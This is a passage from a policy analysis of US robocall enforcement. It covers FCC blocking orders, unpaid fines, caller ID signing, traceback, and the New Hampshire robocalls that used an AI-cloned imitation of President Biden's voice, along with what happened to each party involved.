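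Student loan calls give better evidence of substitution. In December 2022 the FCC ordered carriers to block calls from a company it held responsible for up to 40% of student loan scam calls. Rudolph reported a massive decrease in student loan robocalls and said that many carriers that had tolerated them began to refuse them. But he believes many of the same callers kept calling with scripts about a "debt reduction" or "government grant" instead. Some carriers had treated the order as a ban on student loan calls and kept the callers as customers.

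YouMail's campaign counts have another weakness from September 2022. The company identifies a campaign by the recording it leaves on voicemail, and from that month it saw many more robocalls that left no message. Rudolph suspects that some scammers began hanging up to avoid detection. Counts from late 2022 onwards may therefore overstate the decline of any single campaign. This does not affect the July fall, which came earlier.

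### Earlier campaigns, and a caller that paid

Rupy cites two older cases in which a robocall campaign shrank after the authorities acted against it. Timeshare and holiday robocalls fell by 50% in 2017 after an FCC case against the marketer Adrian Abramovich, and illegal health insurance robocalls fell by 60% in 2019 after FTC enforcement. His sources are the FCC's decision in the case and the FTC's summary of its year, and neither agency had much reason to look for other causes. The FCC did not issue its final fine until 2018, so if the case caused the 2017 fall, an earlier step must have done so.

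Rules on callers can work as well as blocking did when the caller is an ordinary company. Rudolph gives the example of DirecTV, the satellite television firm. Robocalls naming it reached an estimated 87 million in September 2021. The company settled a class action under the 1991 consent law for $17 million in 2022, and the calls fell by more than 99%. National Grid, an energy company, settled a similar case for $38.5 million, and its calls fell by 45%. Rudolph warns that YouMail's counts don't exactly match the calls at issue in the lawsuits. Both companies had names, customers and money to lose, like the telemarketers that the early Registry restrained.

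### Fines that go unpaid

That December, the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2022) proposed fining the Cox and Jones companies. They had 30 days to pay or object and did neither. On August 3, 2023, the agency made the fine final at $299,997,000, then the largest in its history. That is $9,000 for each of the 33,333 calls in the sample, but less than six cents for each of the 5.19 billion calls overall.

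The fine cannot have stopped the calls, which had been rare for almost a year by then. It could still deter others if they expected to pay, but the record gives them little reason to. The FCC cannot sue for an unpaid fine and must refer it to the Department of Justice. It made ten such referrals over robocalls and caller ID between 2018 and 2024, including the Cox and Jones case in September 2023. The department actively pursued two of the first nine, according to the Congressional Research Service, which says the department often cannot find the people concerned or has more urgent cases. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023.

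The figures for 2024 seem to conflict. In its annual report to Congress, *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), the FCC states that neither it nor the attorney general collected any fines under the robocall and caller ID law that year. But the Congressional Research Service states that the Justice Department "recovered" a $9.9 million penalty in 2024 from an Idaho resident who had made thousands of spoofed robocalls.

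Most likely the department won a court judgment for $9.9 million and the man had not paid by the end of the year. He is probably Scott Rhodes, whose unpaid fine the FCC had referred in 2021. Lawyers count a judgment as a recovery even if no money has been collected. The FCC's count may instead have missed a payment, but this is less likely because the agency was reporting the attorney general's collections as well as its own. In the other big case of 2024, a company that had helped to place billions of illegal robocalls accepted a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended payment because the company could not afford it.

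Rosenworcel asked Congress to let the FCC go to court itself. That would help with cases the Justice Department has no time for, but it would do little about defendants who have vanished, who keep their money in Panama or Hungary, or who have none. Commsrisk (2022), a trade publication, instead argues, citing Cox and Jones, that inadequate punishment invites offenders to break the same rules again. That fits what the two men did after their bans. But larger fines would not have changed much, because the men did not respond to the one they got. If any heavier punishment could have stopped them, it was probably prison.

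### Why the order still needed rules on callers

The consent law, the Registry, the ban on fraudulent spoofing and several personal court orders all failed to stop Cox and Jones, and the calls ended shortly after carriers came under pressure. A sceptic can read this as proof that rules on callers are useless, which is hard to dispute if the claim is only about deterrence.

But the FCC could tell carriers to block the calls only because the rules on callers made them illegal. The agency's July 7 notice relied on apparent violations of the 1991 consent law, the Truth in Caller ID Act and the TRACED Act. A warranty pitch and a school's snow closure announcement can look much the same to a carrier, since both are thousands of short calls from one customer. Without those rules, a carrier would have had to decide for itself which recordings to refuse, and the FCC would have had no grounds for ordering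 every other carrier to follow.

Fraud law could have partly served the same purpose, because the recordings were false. But fraud is harder to prove, since it requires showing that a message was untrue and that the caller meant to deceive. The consent rule depends on whether the caller has a signed agreement from the person called, which a lawful telemarketer should be able to produce. None of the companies produced one. The rule would have covered the network's calls even if every word in them had been true.

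The bans were also useful. The FCC cited the earlier cases against Cox and Jones as evidence that they knew the rules, and so had broken them on purpose. The laws on callers also allowed states to go after carriers, since a carrier can be liable for helping illegal callers only if the callers' conduct is illegal. In May 2023, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Consumer Advocate*, Ohio co-led a lawsuit accusing Avid Telecom of knowingly helping illegal robocallers, including defendants in the warranty case.

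None of this refutes Rupy's argument, because he objects to adding duties for callers, not to the existing ones. The warranty calls were already illegal on several grounds. The callers had no consent, did not say who they were, offered an opt-out that didn't work, called numbers on the Registry and displayed misleading caller IDs. Another duty, such as disclosing an AI voice, would not have given the FCC any new power to block these calls. The first rule against a kind of conduct is worth much more than later ones, even if the worst offenders ignore them all, because it gives carriers and regulators something to enforce.

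## Caller ID authentication and other duties on phone carriers

The FCC's 2022 order against the warranty calls named one network, after that network had placed billions of calls. Carriers also have duties that apply at all times. They must vouch for the caller ID on their customers' calls, file a plan with the FCC for combating illegal robocalls, and help investigators trace suspicious calls. The TRACED Act of 2019 led to all three duties in their present form.

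In principle these duties avoid the Registry's weakness, because a fraudster who ignores the law still needs a carrier to reach a phone. But some carriers ignore the law too.

### Vouching for the caller ID

*STIR/SHAKEN* is a technical standard that makes the originating provider responsible for the number a caller displays. (The name joins two acronyms, one for Secure Telephone Identity Revisited and one for a method of handling signed caller information with digital tokens.) The Congressional Research Service describes a process with these steps:

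1. A customer places a call, and the originating provider attaches a digital signature to it.
2. The provider picks one of three levels of trust, according to what it knows about the customer and the number.
3. The signature travels with the call through any intermediate providers.
4. The terminating provider checks the signature. Its software then uses the level of trust to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

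*Full attestation* (A-level) means that the provider knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. *Partial attestation* (B-level) means that the provider knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. *Gateway attestation* (C-level) is for calls the provider cannot verify, such as those arriving from a foreign network.

The signature shows who vouched for a call and how strongly. It cannot show whether the call is a scam, because the system checks only routing data. A fraudster who rents a real number from a provider can therefore get an A-level signature, the highest, without lying about the number. A careless or dishonest provider can also give an A-level signature to a call from a number that isn't its customer's, as Lingo Telecom did for the New Hampshire calls that used a clone of Biden's voice.

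Large carriers had to adopt the caller ID authentication standard by June 30, 2021, and smaller ones got one or two more years. By the end of 2023 the duty covered nearly every provider, though only on the internet-based parts of their networks. Some providers hired another company to sign their calls, which made it harder to tell who was responsible. FCC rules adopted in November 2024 still allow this, but the provider must decide the level of trust itself, and the calls must be signed with its own certificate.

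It is hard to say how many calls the standard has stopped. The Congressional Research Service credits it with a fall of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls between 2021 and 2022, but adds that its effect on the total is difficult to pinpoint. The warranty calls collapsed over the same period. By YouMail's figures they fell by about 25 million a day between autumn 2021 and June 2022, equal to some 18% of all the robocalls Americans were getting in 2021, so that one campaign could account for the whole fall. (Signatures may have helped investigators find the campaign's carriers, in which case the standard deserves part of the credit anyway.)

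### Filing a plan

In 2021 the FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list in which each provider certifies whether it signs its calls and describes how it keeps illegal robocalls off its network. Other providers must not accept calls directly from a company that has not filed or that the FCC has removed.

Removal from the database is a strong sanction on paper. Unlike a fine or a ban, it doesn't depend on the offender's cooperation, because the companies that have to act are the ones connected to the offender in the network, and most of them want to stay in business. In the formula for R, removal affects d, the cut in harm from people who ignore the law.

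Getting into the database has been easy, however, because providers certify themselves. Tom Walker, who led fraud investigations at AT&T and T-Mobile for 20 years, described one bad filing with the FCC, according to Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*. A company called Chase Tech submitted a medical journal article about hysterectomies as its plan against robocalls and listed a victim of identity theft as its contact. The FCC removed Chase Tech ten months after Walker reported the stolen identity and nine months after traceback reports listed the company as unresponsive.

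The FCC has tightened the filing rules since then. In December 2024 it adopted an annual recertification, a filing fee, a requirement to update records promptly and higher fines for false information. The FCC (2026) proposed further obligations on July 22, the day Rupy testified. Rupy supports vetting companies before they enter the database. A bill before Congress, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, would also make providers post a bond before doing business. The main problem with fines has been collecting them from companies that vanish, and a bond would give the government something to collect.

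### Tracing a call

A *traceback* starts with one suspicious call. The lead may come from a complaint, the police, a business whose name the callers are using, or YouMail, which passes on voicemails its users have flagged. The Industry Traceback Group enters the call in a secure website and notifies the terminating provider, which checks its records and names the company that handed it the call. That company names the one before it, and so on until the trace reaches the originating provider or a company fails to answer. Once identified, the originating provider must investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, if necessary by closing the account.

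Tracing a call used to be much slower because investigators needed a separate subpoena for each company on its route. Since January 8, 2024, providers have had to answer traceback requests within 24 hours.

The group began 3,606 traces of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, or one for every 14.6 million robocalls that year. One trace can expose a campaign of millions of calls, so this ratio understates the effort. But with so few traces relative to calls, an illegal caller's chance of being traced depends heavily on which campaigns people notice.

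If a provider keeps carrying illegal calls, the FCC can order other companies to block its traffic. The FCC first sends the provider a notice describing the suspicious calls. If the provider doesn't respond adequately or the calls continue, the FCC issues an initial order giving it a last chance to comply. If it still fails to comply, a final order requires the next companies along the route to stop accepting its calls, starting 30 days later.

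In one 2024 case, Veriwave had apparently been originating calls about a "National Tax Relief Program". The calls had increased in the three months before the tax filing season opened on January 29. The FCC sent its notice on April 4, got no reply, and issued the initial order on July 8, long after the season had ended. In the warranty case, by contrast, the FCC went from letters to an order covering all carriers in two weeks.

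### How much traffic carries a signature

TNS, which sells call-screening software to carriers, measured how much traffic arrived with a valid signature in 2025. Its headline result is 85% between the seven largest carriers and 17.5% between smaller ones. The 85% seems to leave out VoIP, though, because the company's own chart gives a lower figure for all calls:

| Type of call | Signed, between the largest carriers | Signed, between smaller carriers |
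| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile and landline | 85% | 21% |
| VoIP | 35% | 13% |
| All calls | 79% | 17.5% |

The VoIP row matters most because a disproportionate number of unlawful calls start with VoIP providers. Even between the largest carriers, only about a third of VoIP calls arrive signed. If the totals are simple weighted averages, VoIP makes up about 12% of calls between the largest carriers and around 40% of calls between smaller ones, so smaller carriers handle a higher proportion of risky traffic and receive signatures on less of it.

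Many signatures are missing because of old equipment, not misconduct. The signature travels as data with an internet call, and older phone equipment, known as TDM (time-division multiplexing), can't carry it. A correctly signed call loses its signature when it crosses an older link, and companies further along can't recover it. TNS found no signature on about 40% of traffic that the largest carriers exchange over such links. Small and rural carriers often can't afford to replace the equipment, and the signing rule applies only to internet-based networks. The 17.5% figure therefore measures how little of this traffic anyone can check, and is weak evidence of how many small carriers break the rules.

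Signatures are sometimes wrong. TNS saw A-level signatures on as much as 13% of traffic from invalid numbers, which no customer could have had the right to use. In some networks, as much as 20% of signed traffic had a higher level than it should have. These figures are worst cases, and TNS profits if carriers conclude that signatures aren't enough and buy analytics as well, but the Lingo case confirms that carriers do sometimes sign calls at the wrong level.

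About 45% of all US calls have full attestation, according to the Congressional Research Service. A terminating provider can't block the rest without cutting off rural callers, many calls from abroad and many ordinary businesses.

### How illegal callers adapt

Rupy told Congress about several ways around these duties, drawing on what the Industry Traceback Group had reported to the FCC. The simplest is to use a new company. In early 2026, traces found an average of 30 or more providers a month that were new to the group, compared with about 23 in 2023 and 2024. Not all of them are dishonest, and the group may have widened its search. Some filings in the database used the stolen identities of real companies.

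Other callers make illegal calls look like ordinary calls from an unrelated, legitimate business. Some have apparently done this by hacking private branch exchanges, the internal phone systems that offices use. The group also found about 45 traces in which spoofed calls had A-level signatures because they came from compromised calling platforms. In these cases the signature was misleading even though the provider may have done nothing dishonest.

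*SIM boxes* are devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and place calls through all of them. To a carrier, the calls appear to come from many ordinary mobile customers, and they bypass STIR/SHAKEN checks. TNS estimates that at least 15% of the calls it tagged as spam were linked to SIM box operations. In September 2025 the US Secret Service reported dismantling a large network of SIM boxes.

SIM boxes cost more than calling over the internet, so callers may have turned to them because other routes had become harder. They also need equipment inside the United States, which Rupy points out could let prosecutors act against operations whose foreign organisers they cannot reach. The Industry Traceback Group and the big mobile carriers set up a task force on SIM boxes. USTelecom, the group's parent association, has reported a decline in illegal calls from them.

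This substitution leaves callers worse off than before. A caller who moves from cheap internet lines to a rack of SIM cards can make fewer calls for the same money and runs a greater risk of arrest. How much that reduces the harm depends on how much fraudsters earn per call, and the move towards live calls aimed at chosen victims suggests that some can afford the higher cost.

### Why one careless carrier is enough

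Even if 99% of carriers obey the duty to screen customers, it can stop far fewer than 99% of illegal calls, because callers refused by one carrier can go to another. If 99% of the 714 providers in the 2024 traces had turned a fraudster away, seven would still have been available, and the fraudster needs only one. The duty therefore has the same compliance problem that made the Registry fail, and the least careful provider limits what it can achieve.

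This holds more strongly for the company that lets a call in than for the network as a whole. A single careful company later on the route may be enough to stop a call, but companies there have less to go on. They receive legal and illegal calls mixed together from a neighbouring company, and the calls most likely to need checking are the least likely to have a signature.

Carriers also have more to lose than callers. Someone who ignores the Registry can keep calling until a court rules against them, and often afterwards. A provider that ignores a trace can lose every route for its calls at once if the FCC removes it from the database. Whether the rules are only as effective as the most careless carrier depends largely on how long the FCC takes to remove such carriers.

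### The dispute over traceback

The phone industry argues that the system works. Rupy told Congress that a trace can reduce illegal calls even without enforcement action, because the originating provider usually warns the caller or closes the account. The share of completed traces that ended this way fell to 69% in 2024, close to its 2022 level of nearly 70%.

In these percentages, a warning counts the same as a disconnection, and a trace that hits a dead end doesn't count because it is not complete.

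Walker examined providers that did not respond to trace requests, using reports that the Industry Traceback Group published quarterly after two senators asked for more openness. Between April 2023 and December 2024, 49 providers each received more than five trace requests and reportedly failed to respond to at least 85% of them. The FCC removed 31 of the 49 from the database, after an average of two years. The other 18 were still in good standing when Walker wrote to the agency at the end of 2025.

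Most carriers do answer. The 49 are a small share of the companies that appear in traces, under 7% even when compared with the 714 for 2024 alone. But a trace could end at any one of them, and two years is a long time for a business that can place tens of millions of calls a day. The warranty network placed 5.19 billion calls in three months.

Walker also examined 1.77 million complaints that the FTC published between October 2024 and July 2025. He found that 74% of them listed caller numbers assigned to 23 providers, which mainly sell VoIP numbers to users and resellers. These providers seem to control about 19% of assigned numbers. On those figures, one of their numbers was about 12 times as likely to appear in a complaint as a number from any other provider. Walker reasons that if most illegal callers were spoofing, the numbers in complaints would be spread across all providers in proportion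 to size. He concludes that easy access to real numbers is a bigger problem than spoofing.

That conclusion probably goes in the right direction, but 74% doesn't measure the share of calls with genuine numbers. Spoofers may prefer certain ranges instead of picking at random. Businesses that make many outgoing calls also tend to buy this kind of number, so the 23 providers would have a high share of complaints even if all their customers were honest. Still, those explanations seem unlikely to account for all of a twelvefold gap. CyberScoop adds some support, reporting that the FCC said most of its investigations into illegal robocalls have involved resold numbers.

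If Walker is right, STIR/SHAKEN deals with the smaller part of the problem. Under the system, a caller who rents a number gets a correct signature and a better chance of getting through. Commsrisk, which is openly hostile to the FCC and the American carriers, calls the system a failure for this reason and complains that people see a green tick on scam calls.

Walker is much closer to the industry on traceback than the tone of the coverage suggests. He calls it the single most effective means of reducing illegal robocalls, but complains that the FCC acts on very few of the results. The agency's account of 2024 supports him to some extent, since it describes only five formal notices to providers about suspected illegal traffic, compared with 3,606 robocall traces. Rupy and Walker largely agree that tracing followed by enforcement works, but they differ over how often enforcement follows.

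Outsiders will find this harder to settle from now on, because the quarterly reports stopped after 2024. The annual report to Congress still includes a spreadsheet of providers, but the 2024 edition came out on December 23, 2025, almost a year after the period it covers, and a listed company may have shut down by then.

### The 2025 removals

In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 providers to fix their database filings or explain why they should stay in the database. In early August 2025 it removed 185 providers, all of which had appeared in at least one trace as the originating provider, the gateway provider or a company that didn't respond to the trace. Later that month it removed more than 1,200 others, bringing the total to about 1,400. Some of Walker's 31 were probably among the 185, which would help explain the two-year average. A coalition of 51 attorneys general also sent warning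 letters to 37 providers that August.

The total overstates the effect on illegal calls. The 185 had a known connection to suspicious traffic, while many of the others may simply have had bad paperwork, or no customers. Still, if removals work, scam and sales robocalls should have fallen afterwards by more than other kinds. YouMail's totals, together with the scam and sales figures that PIRG and YouMail published, give these monthly averages in billions:

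| Kind of robocall | January–September 2025 | October–December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam and sales | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| All others, such as reminders | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Scam and sales calls fell by about 15% in the last three months of 2025. But other robocalls fell by a similar proportion, and removing shady carriers should have little effect on calls like appointment reminders, so most of the drop probably had some other cause. The July 2026 column is more encouraging. By then the other calls had recovered and scam and sales calls had not, as one would expect if the removals did some good. But that is only one month, and 2.1 billion was the average in 2024, so the FCC may have done no more than help end an unusually bad year.

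### Lawsuits against providers

Providers also face lawsuits, such as the one that Ohio and other states brought against Avid Telecom. Federal telemarketing rules forbid a company from giving substantial help to a telemarketer that it knows is breaking the law, or would know if it hadn't avoided finding out. In 2024 a federal trial court weakened that threat by ruling that Section 230 shielded Stratics Networks, whose service put customers' recorded messages into people's voicemail, from the government's claim over those messages. Section 230 is a 1996 law that protects internet services from liability for what other people publish through them.

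If other courts follow this reasoning, a provider could have some protection even where it had good reason to suspect its customers. But one trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an ordinary phone carrier resembles a website less than a voicemail service does. The ruling should also have little effect on the database, because a company loses its place there for a false filing or for ignoring trace requests, whatever its customers said in their messages.

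### Access to phone numbers

The FCC has recently tried harder to control who gets phone numbers. Since 2015, some VoIP providers have been able to get numbers directly from the national numbering administrators instead of through a carrier (Mercer 2026, *FCC Weighs New Security Checks for Direct U.S. Phone Number Access*). This *direct access* lowers costs and encourages competition. It also gives small companies a supply of genuine numbers.

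In December 2025 the FCC applied the same certification rules to every VoIP provider with direct access to phone numbers, including those that had obtained it under older, looser terms. They had 30 days from the date the rules took effect to file or lose their authorisation. On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to require new national security certifications from VoIP providers, both existing holders and new applicants, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The vote also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access, according to Fox Business' *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). WVOC's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026) reports that providers using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE also face restrictions.

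The ban on the three Chinese companies will probably do little to reduce robocalls. Fewer than 10% of recent traces involved calls from abroad, and even if that figure is too low, none of the evidence about resold numbers or unresponsive providers implicates China's state carriers in particular. The FCC is also concerned about espionage, which may be a good separate reason for the ban. Commsrisk had already accused the agency of singling out the same three companies for weak database filings while missing hundreds of other bad filings.

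The certifications could matter more, but they cover only companies that apply to the FCC for numbers directly, not fraudsters who rent numbers from a reseller. In March the FCC (2026) proposed to extend the certification and disclosure rules to every provider that receives numbers, directly or indirectly, which would cover the reseller route found in most of its investigations. In April the FCC (2026) also proposed stronger checks by originating providers on new and renewing customers. Providers must already vet their customers but can largely decide how.

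On September 2 the FCC asked for comments on a public scorecard rating how well each provider protects people from illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). The agency hopes that consumers will compare providers and that the companies will improve as a result. This may work for the big mobile companies, which compete for ordinary customers and already sign most of their calls. But it gives a small VoIP firm that depends on robocall traffic no reason to change, since its customers are the callers, and some of them would be glad to find a provider with a low score. The scorecard would be more useful to other carriers deciding whose traffic to accept.

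## The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a recorded call in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. Investigators identified everyone from the man who ordered the call to a carrier that put it on the phone network, so one can compare what happened to each.

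### From script to phone call in two days

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The Phillips campaign denied any involvement, and Kramer has also said the campaign knew nothing about the calls.

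In its order fining Kramer, the FCC used his emails to reconstruct how he prepared the call. On Friday, January 19, he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, for a Sunday night robocall. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to a street magician in New Orleans who knew how to use AI tools. Kramer had written the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. At 10:13 the magician sent back two versions of the audio. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

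Kramer also chose the caller ID deliberately. Biden was not on the ballot, and a former chair of the state Democratic Party was helping to run a write-in campaign for him. Kramer found the former chair's number in federal election filings and told Voice Broadcasting to display it. The 9,581 calls went out between about 6:15 and 7:12 pm. Confused voters soon began calling the former chair, who spent that evening and the next day correcting the message.

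### Tracing the calls

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the call because he had spoofed the number. He was wrong, because a traceback does not rely on the displayed number.

The former chair reported the calls on Monday morning. Two call-blocking companies, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped identify them, and the Industry Traceback Group traced them to Lingo Telecom, the originating provider for 3,978 of the 9,581 calls. Lingo identified its customer as Life Corporation and suspended that company's service. New Hampshire's attorney general named Lingo and Life Corporation on February 6, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). That was 16 days after the calls and two weeks after the primary.

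The next day Life told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting, which has the same owners, had used its equipment for Kramer. The public learned his name on February 23, when the magician spoke to NBC News, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

The trace worked because every company along the route kept records and answered questions. Life had been Lingo's customer for 16 years. Kramer might have been right if the trail had led to one of the carriers that ignore trace requests.

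### What happened to each party

| Party | Part in the calls | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steve Kramer | Ordered them | $6 million fine, unpaid; acquittal on 22 criminal charges; $22,500 civil award, which he refuses to pay |
| The magician | Made the audio | Reported suspension of his account with the voice service |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Dialled and transmitted them | Court-approved settlement with a compliance plan |
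| Lingo Telecom | Put 3,978 on the network | $1 million settlement and a three-year compliance plan |

The FCC fined Kramer for spoofing, and the AI voice was only supporting evidence of his intent. It counted $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the proposed fine, but he never contested it. On December 3, 2024, the FCC referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which has a poor record of collecting such debts. Kramer was still refusing to pay a year later, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and no payment or collection lawsuit has come to light since.

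A Supreme Court decision in June 2026 explains why Kramer could refuse to pay his FCC fine, as he had already done. AT&T and Verizon had argued that the FCC's fines deprived them of a jury trial. The court upheld the fines because FCC orders do not compel anyone to pay, and the Justice Department has to sue if the target refuses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). Experts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers* (2026) think some companies may now consider not paying.

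New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted ordering the calls and testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. According to Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), he argued that the laws didn't apply. He called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and noted that the message never used Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate there. The jury acquitted him of all charges on June 13, 2025.

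He did worse in a civil case, where he never appeared. On November 21, 2025, a federal court awarded $7,500 to each of three voters who had sued him alongside the League of Women Voters. It found that he had broken the 1991 consent law, the Voting Rights Act and two state laws, and it permanently barred him from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls. He says he will not pay this either, but the ban may matter more than the money because the court can punish him if he violates it.

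Unlike the warranty callers, Kramer lives in the United States, had a business and a reputation, and confessed. The telemarketers who obeyed the early Registry had much the same things to lose. Even though the jury acquitted him, the prospect of decades in prison would probably deter most political consultants. But he has so far paid none of the FCC's fine, the largest sanction anyone imposed.

Lingo had far more reason to cooperate than Kramer, who ignored his fine. On the day New Hampshire named the company, the FCC warned that other carriers could refuse all of its traffic unless it dealt with the illegal calls within 48 hours.

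The carrier broke the rules by giving the calls an A-level signature, the highest, relying on Life's promise to check its customers' numbers. The FCC first proposed a $2 million penalty, arguing that the false signature made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

The settlement, set out in the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), halved the penalty and spread it over four instalments, the last due in August 2025. Lingo may give a call an A-level signature only if it supplied the displayed number itself. It must also collect documents on certain business customers, check those customers for past robocall violations, and refuse payment in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency. These duties last until August 2027.

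Under these terms, Lingo could not have given the New Hampshire calls an A-level signature, though they might still have gone through with a lower one. The other 5,603 calls entered the network through other providers, which the settlement does not bind.

It is unclear whether Lingo has paid its penalty. The FCC said nobody collected any robocall fines in 2024, but that statement covers only the consent and caller ID laws, and Lingo was penalized for breaking the signing rules. The FCC sent a copy of the settlement to two lawyers at another firm and to Kevin Rupy, whose testimony against new duties on callers opened this subject. Rupy was apparently representing Lingo, which is relevant to how much weight to give his account of how well carriers behave.

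Voice Broadcasting and Life settled with the voters and the League of Women Voters. The companies acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League, and agreed to adopt a plan to prevent similar calls.

### The voice service

The magician made the audio with ElevenLabs, whose website lets customers copy voices. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, identified the company four days after the calls. He runs Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices and so stood to gain from the publicity, but the FCC reached the same conclusion.

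Bloomberg reported on January 27, 2024, that ElevenLabs had traced the audio to its creator and suspended his account, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). The company declined to discuss the case. ElevenLabs required a credit card for voice cloning, so it could probably identify him. It was not clear whether it gave this information to the authorities.

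ElevenLabs' own detection tool gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs when Bloomberg ran the phone recording through it. After Pindrop removed the background noise and silences, the same tool gave the cleaned version an 84% match. Phone calls strip out much of the detail that such tools rely on.

The magician's account was suspended after the calls had ended. Kramer did not need an account himself, and he could have hired someone else for another $150.

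### The ruling on AI voices

On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled that the limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices in the 1991 consent law cover AI-generated voices. AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial voices. A telemarketer who uses one needs written consent, even if a live agent controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The agency's news release (FCC, 2024) overstated the ruling by announcing that AI-generated voices in robocalls were now illegal, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024).

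The ruling would have made little difference in New Hampshire even if it had come earlier, because Kramer's message was a recording and the 1991 law already covered recordings of both human and machine voices. The ruling is more useful against software that talks to people live, where a caller might otherwise claim that the call used neither a recording nor an artificial voice.

The FCC's choice to fine Kramer for spoofing also makes sense. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ban on fraudulent spoofing covers every kind of phone, while the consent law restricts recorded calls to landlines only if the calls advertise something.

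In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to disclose when a call is AI-generated. By mid-2025 the agency was showing signs of moving towards looser AI rules, according to the Associated Press.

### Whether the ruling cut such calls

Soon after the FCC's ruling, R Street Institute's *The government can't stop those AI robocalls, so stay skeptical* predicted that the decision would do little. The think tank pointed out that the FCC had only confirmed existing law, and that unwanted robocalls had continued in enormous numbers since Congress restricted them in 1991. It concluded that voters would have to protect themselves, with help from publicity and voluntary efforts by technology companies.

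R Street was right that the ruling confirmed existing law, and its prediction is plausible for callers who already ignored the consent rule. But it overstated its evidence by claiming that Americans receive more than 50 billion robocalls a year that break the 1991 law. That is roughly the total for all robocalls, many of which are legal. R Street also considered only prohibitions on callers, not pressure on carriers, which had nearly ended the warranty calls less than two years earlier.

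No one has published a count of robocalls that use AI voices, so nobody can test the prediction directly. The total number of robocalls doesn't show how many use AI voices.

Evidence on cloned voices in phone fraud is just as limited. The Congressional Research Service reports more than $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2025, but the scammers most often made contact by automated text message, and the figure does not count cloned-voice cases separately. The service lists AI among the ways scammers may adapt but does not estimate how often they use it. The Industry Traceback Group's figures show more live scam calls aimed at chosen victims. A copy of a relative's or boss's voice would be most useful in those calls, but these figures do not count cloned voices separately either.

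Better figures will be hard to get. Victims may not know that a voice was cloned, and few have a recording to test. Tests can also fail, as when ElevenLabs' tool initially missed audio made with the company's own software. The lack of figures is therefore poor evidence that cloning is rare, and it does not support claims that cloning is behind the recent rise in fraud losses.

### If the magician had used a downloaded model

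ElevenLabs could suspend the magician because he had made the audio through its website. If he had run a downloadable voice model on his own computer, there would have been no account to close and no credit card on file. Pindrop could have compared the recording with its samples from more than 100 voice systems and perhaps identified the model, but not the person who used it.

Investigators would have found Kramer however he got the voice, because Lingo's records led them to Life and Life's records led them to him. Anyone who wants to reach thousands of phones in an hour needs a carrier, whatever software they use.

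In New Hampshire, though, Lingo suspended Life only after the whole campaign was over. Blocking the warranty network was worthwhile even after billions of calls because it had to keep calling for months to make money, but Kramer needed only one evening. To stop someone like him, a carrier has to refuse the calls before or while they go out, which in this case meant checking whether Life's customer had any right to the number.

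Carriers have even less evidence of fraud when a fraudster copies one person's voice and phones that person's parents. The fraudster can call from an ordinary mobile phone and display its real number, so the signature would be correct and the carrier would see nothing unusual. If the fraudster made the voice with a downloaded model, no voice-cloning service would see anything either. The parents' bank might be the only company with a chance to notice the fraud, when they try to send the money.

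## Legal duties on AI deployers and the people who run open-weight models

A duty to disclose AI voices would not have stopped Steve Kramer, who wanted voters to think they were hearing the president. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since written much broader duties for deployers, aimed mainly at employers, banks, schools and hospitals. As of early December 2026, most of these duties have not taken effect, so nobody can yet measure how much harm they prevent. But one can work out whose behaviour they could change and which harms that could reduce.

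### The EU's deployer duties

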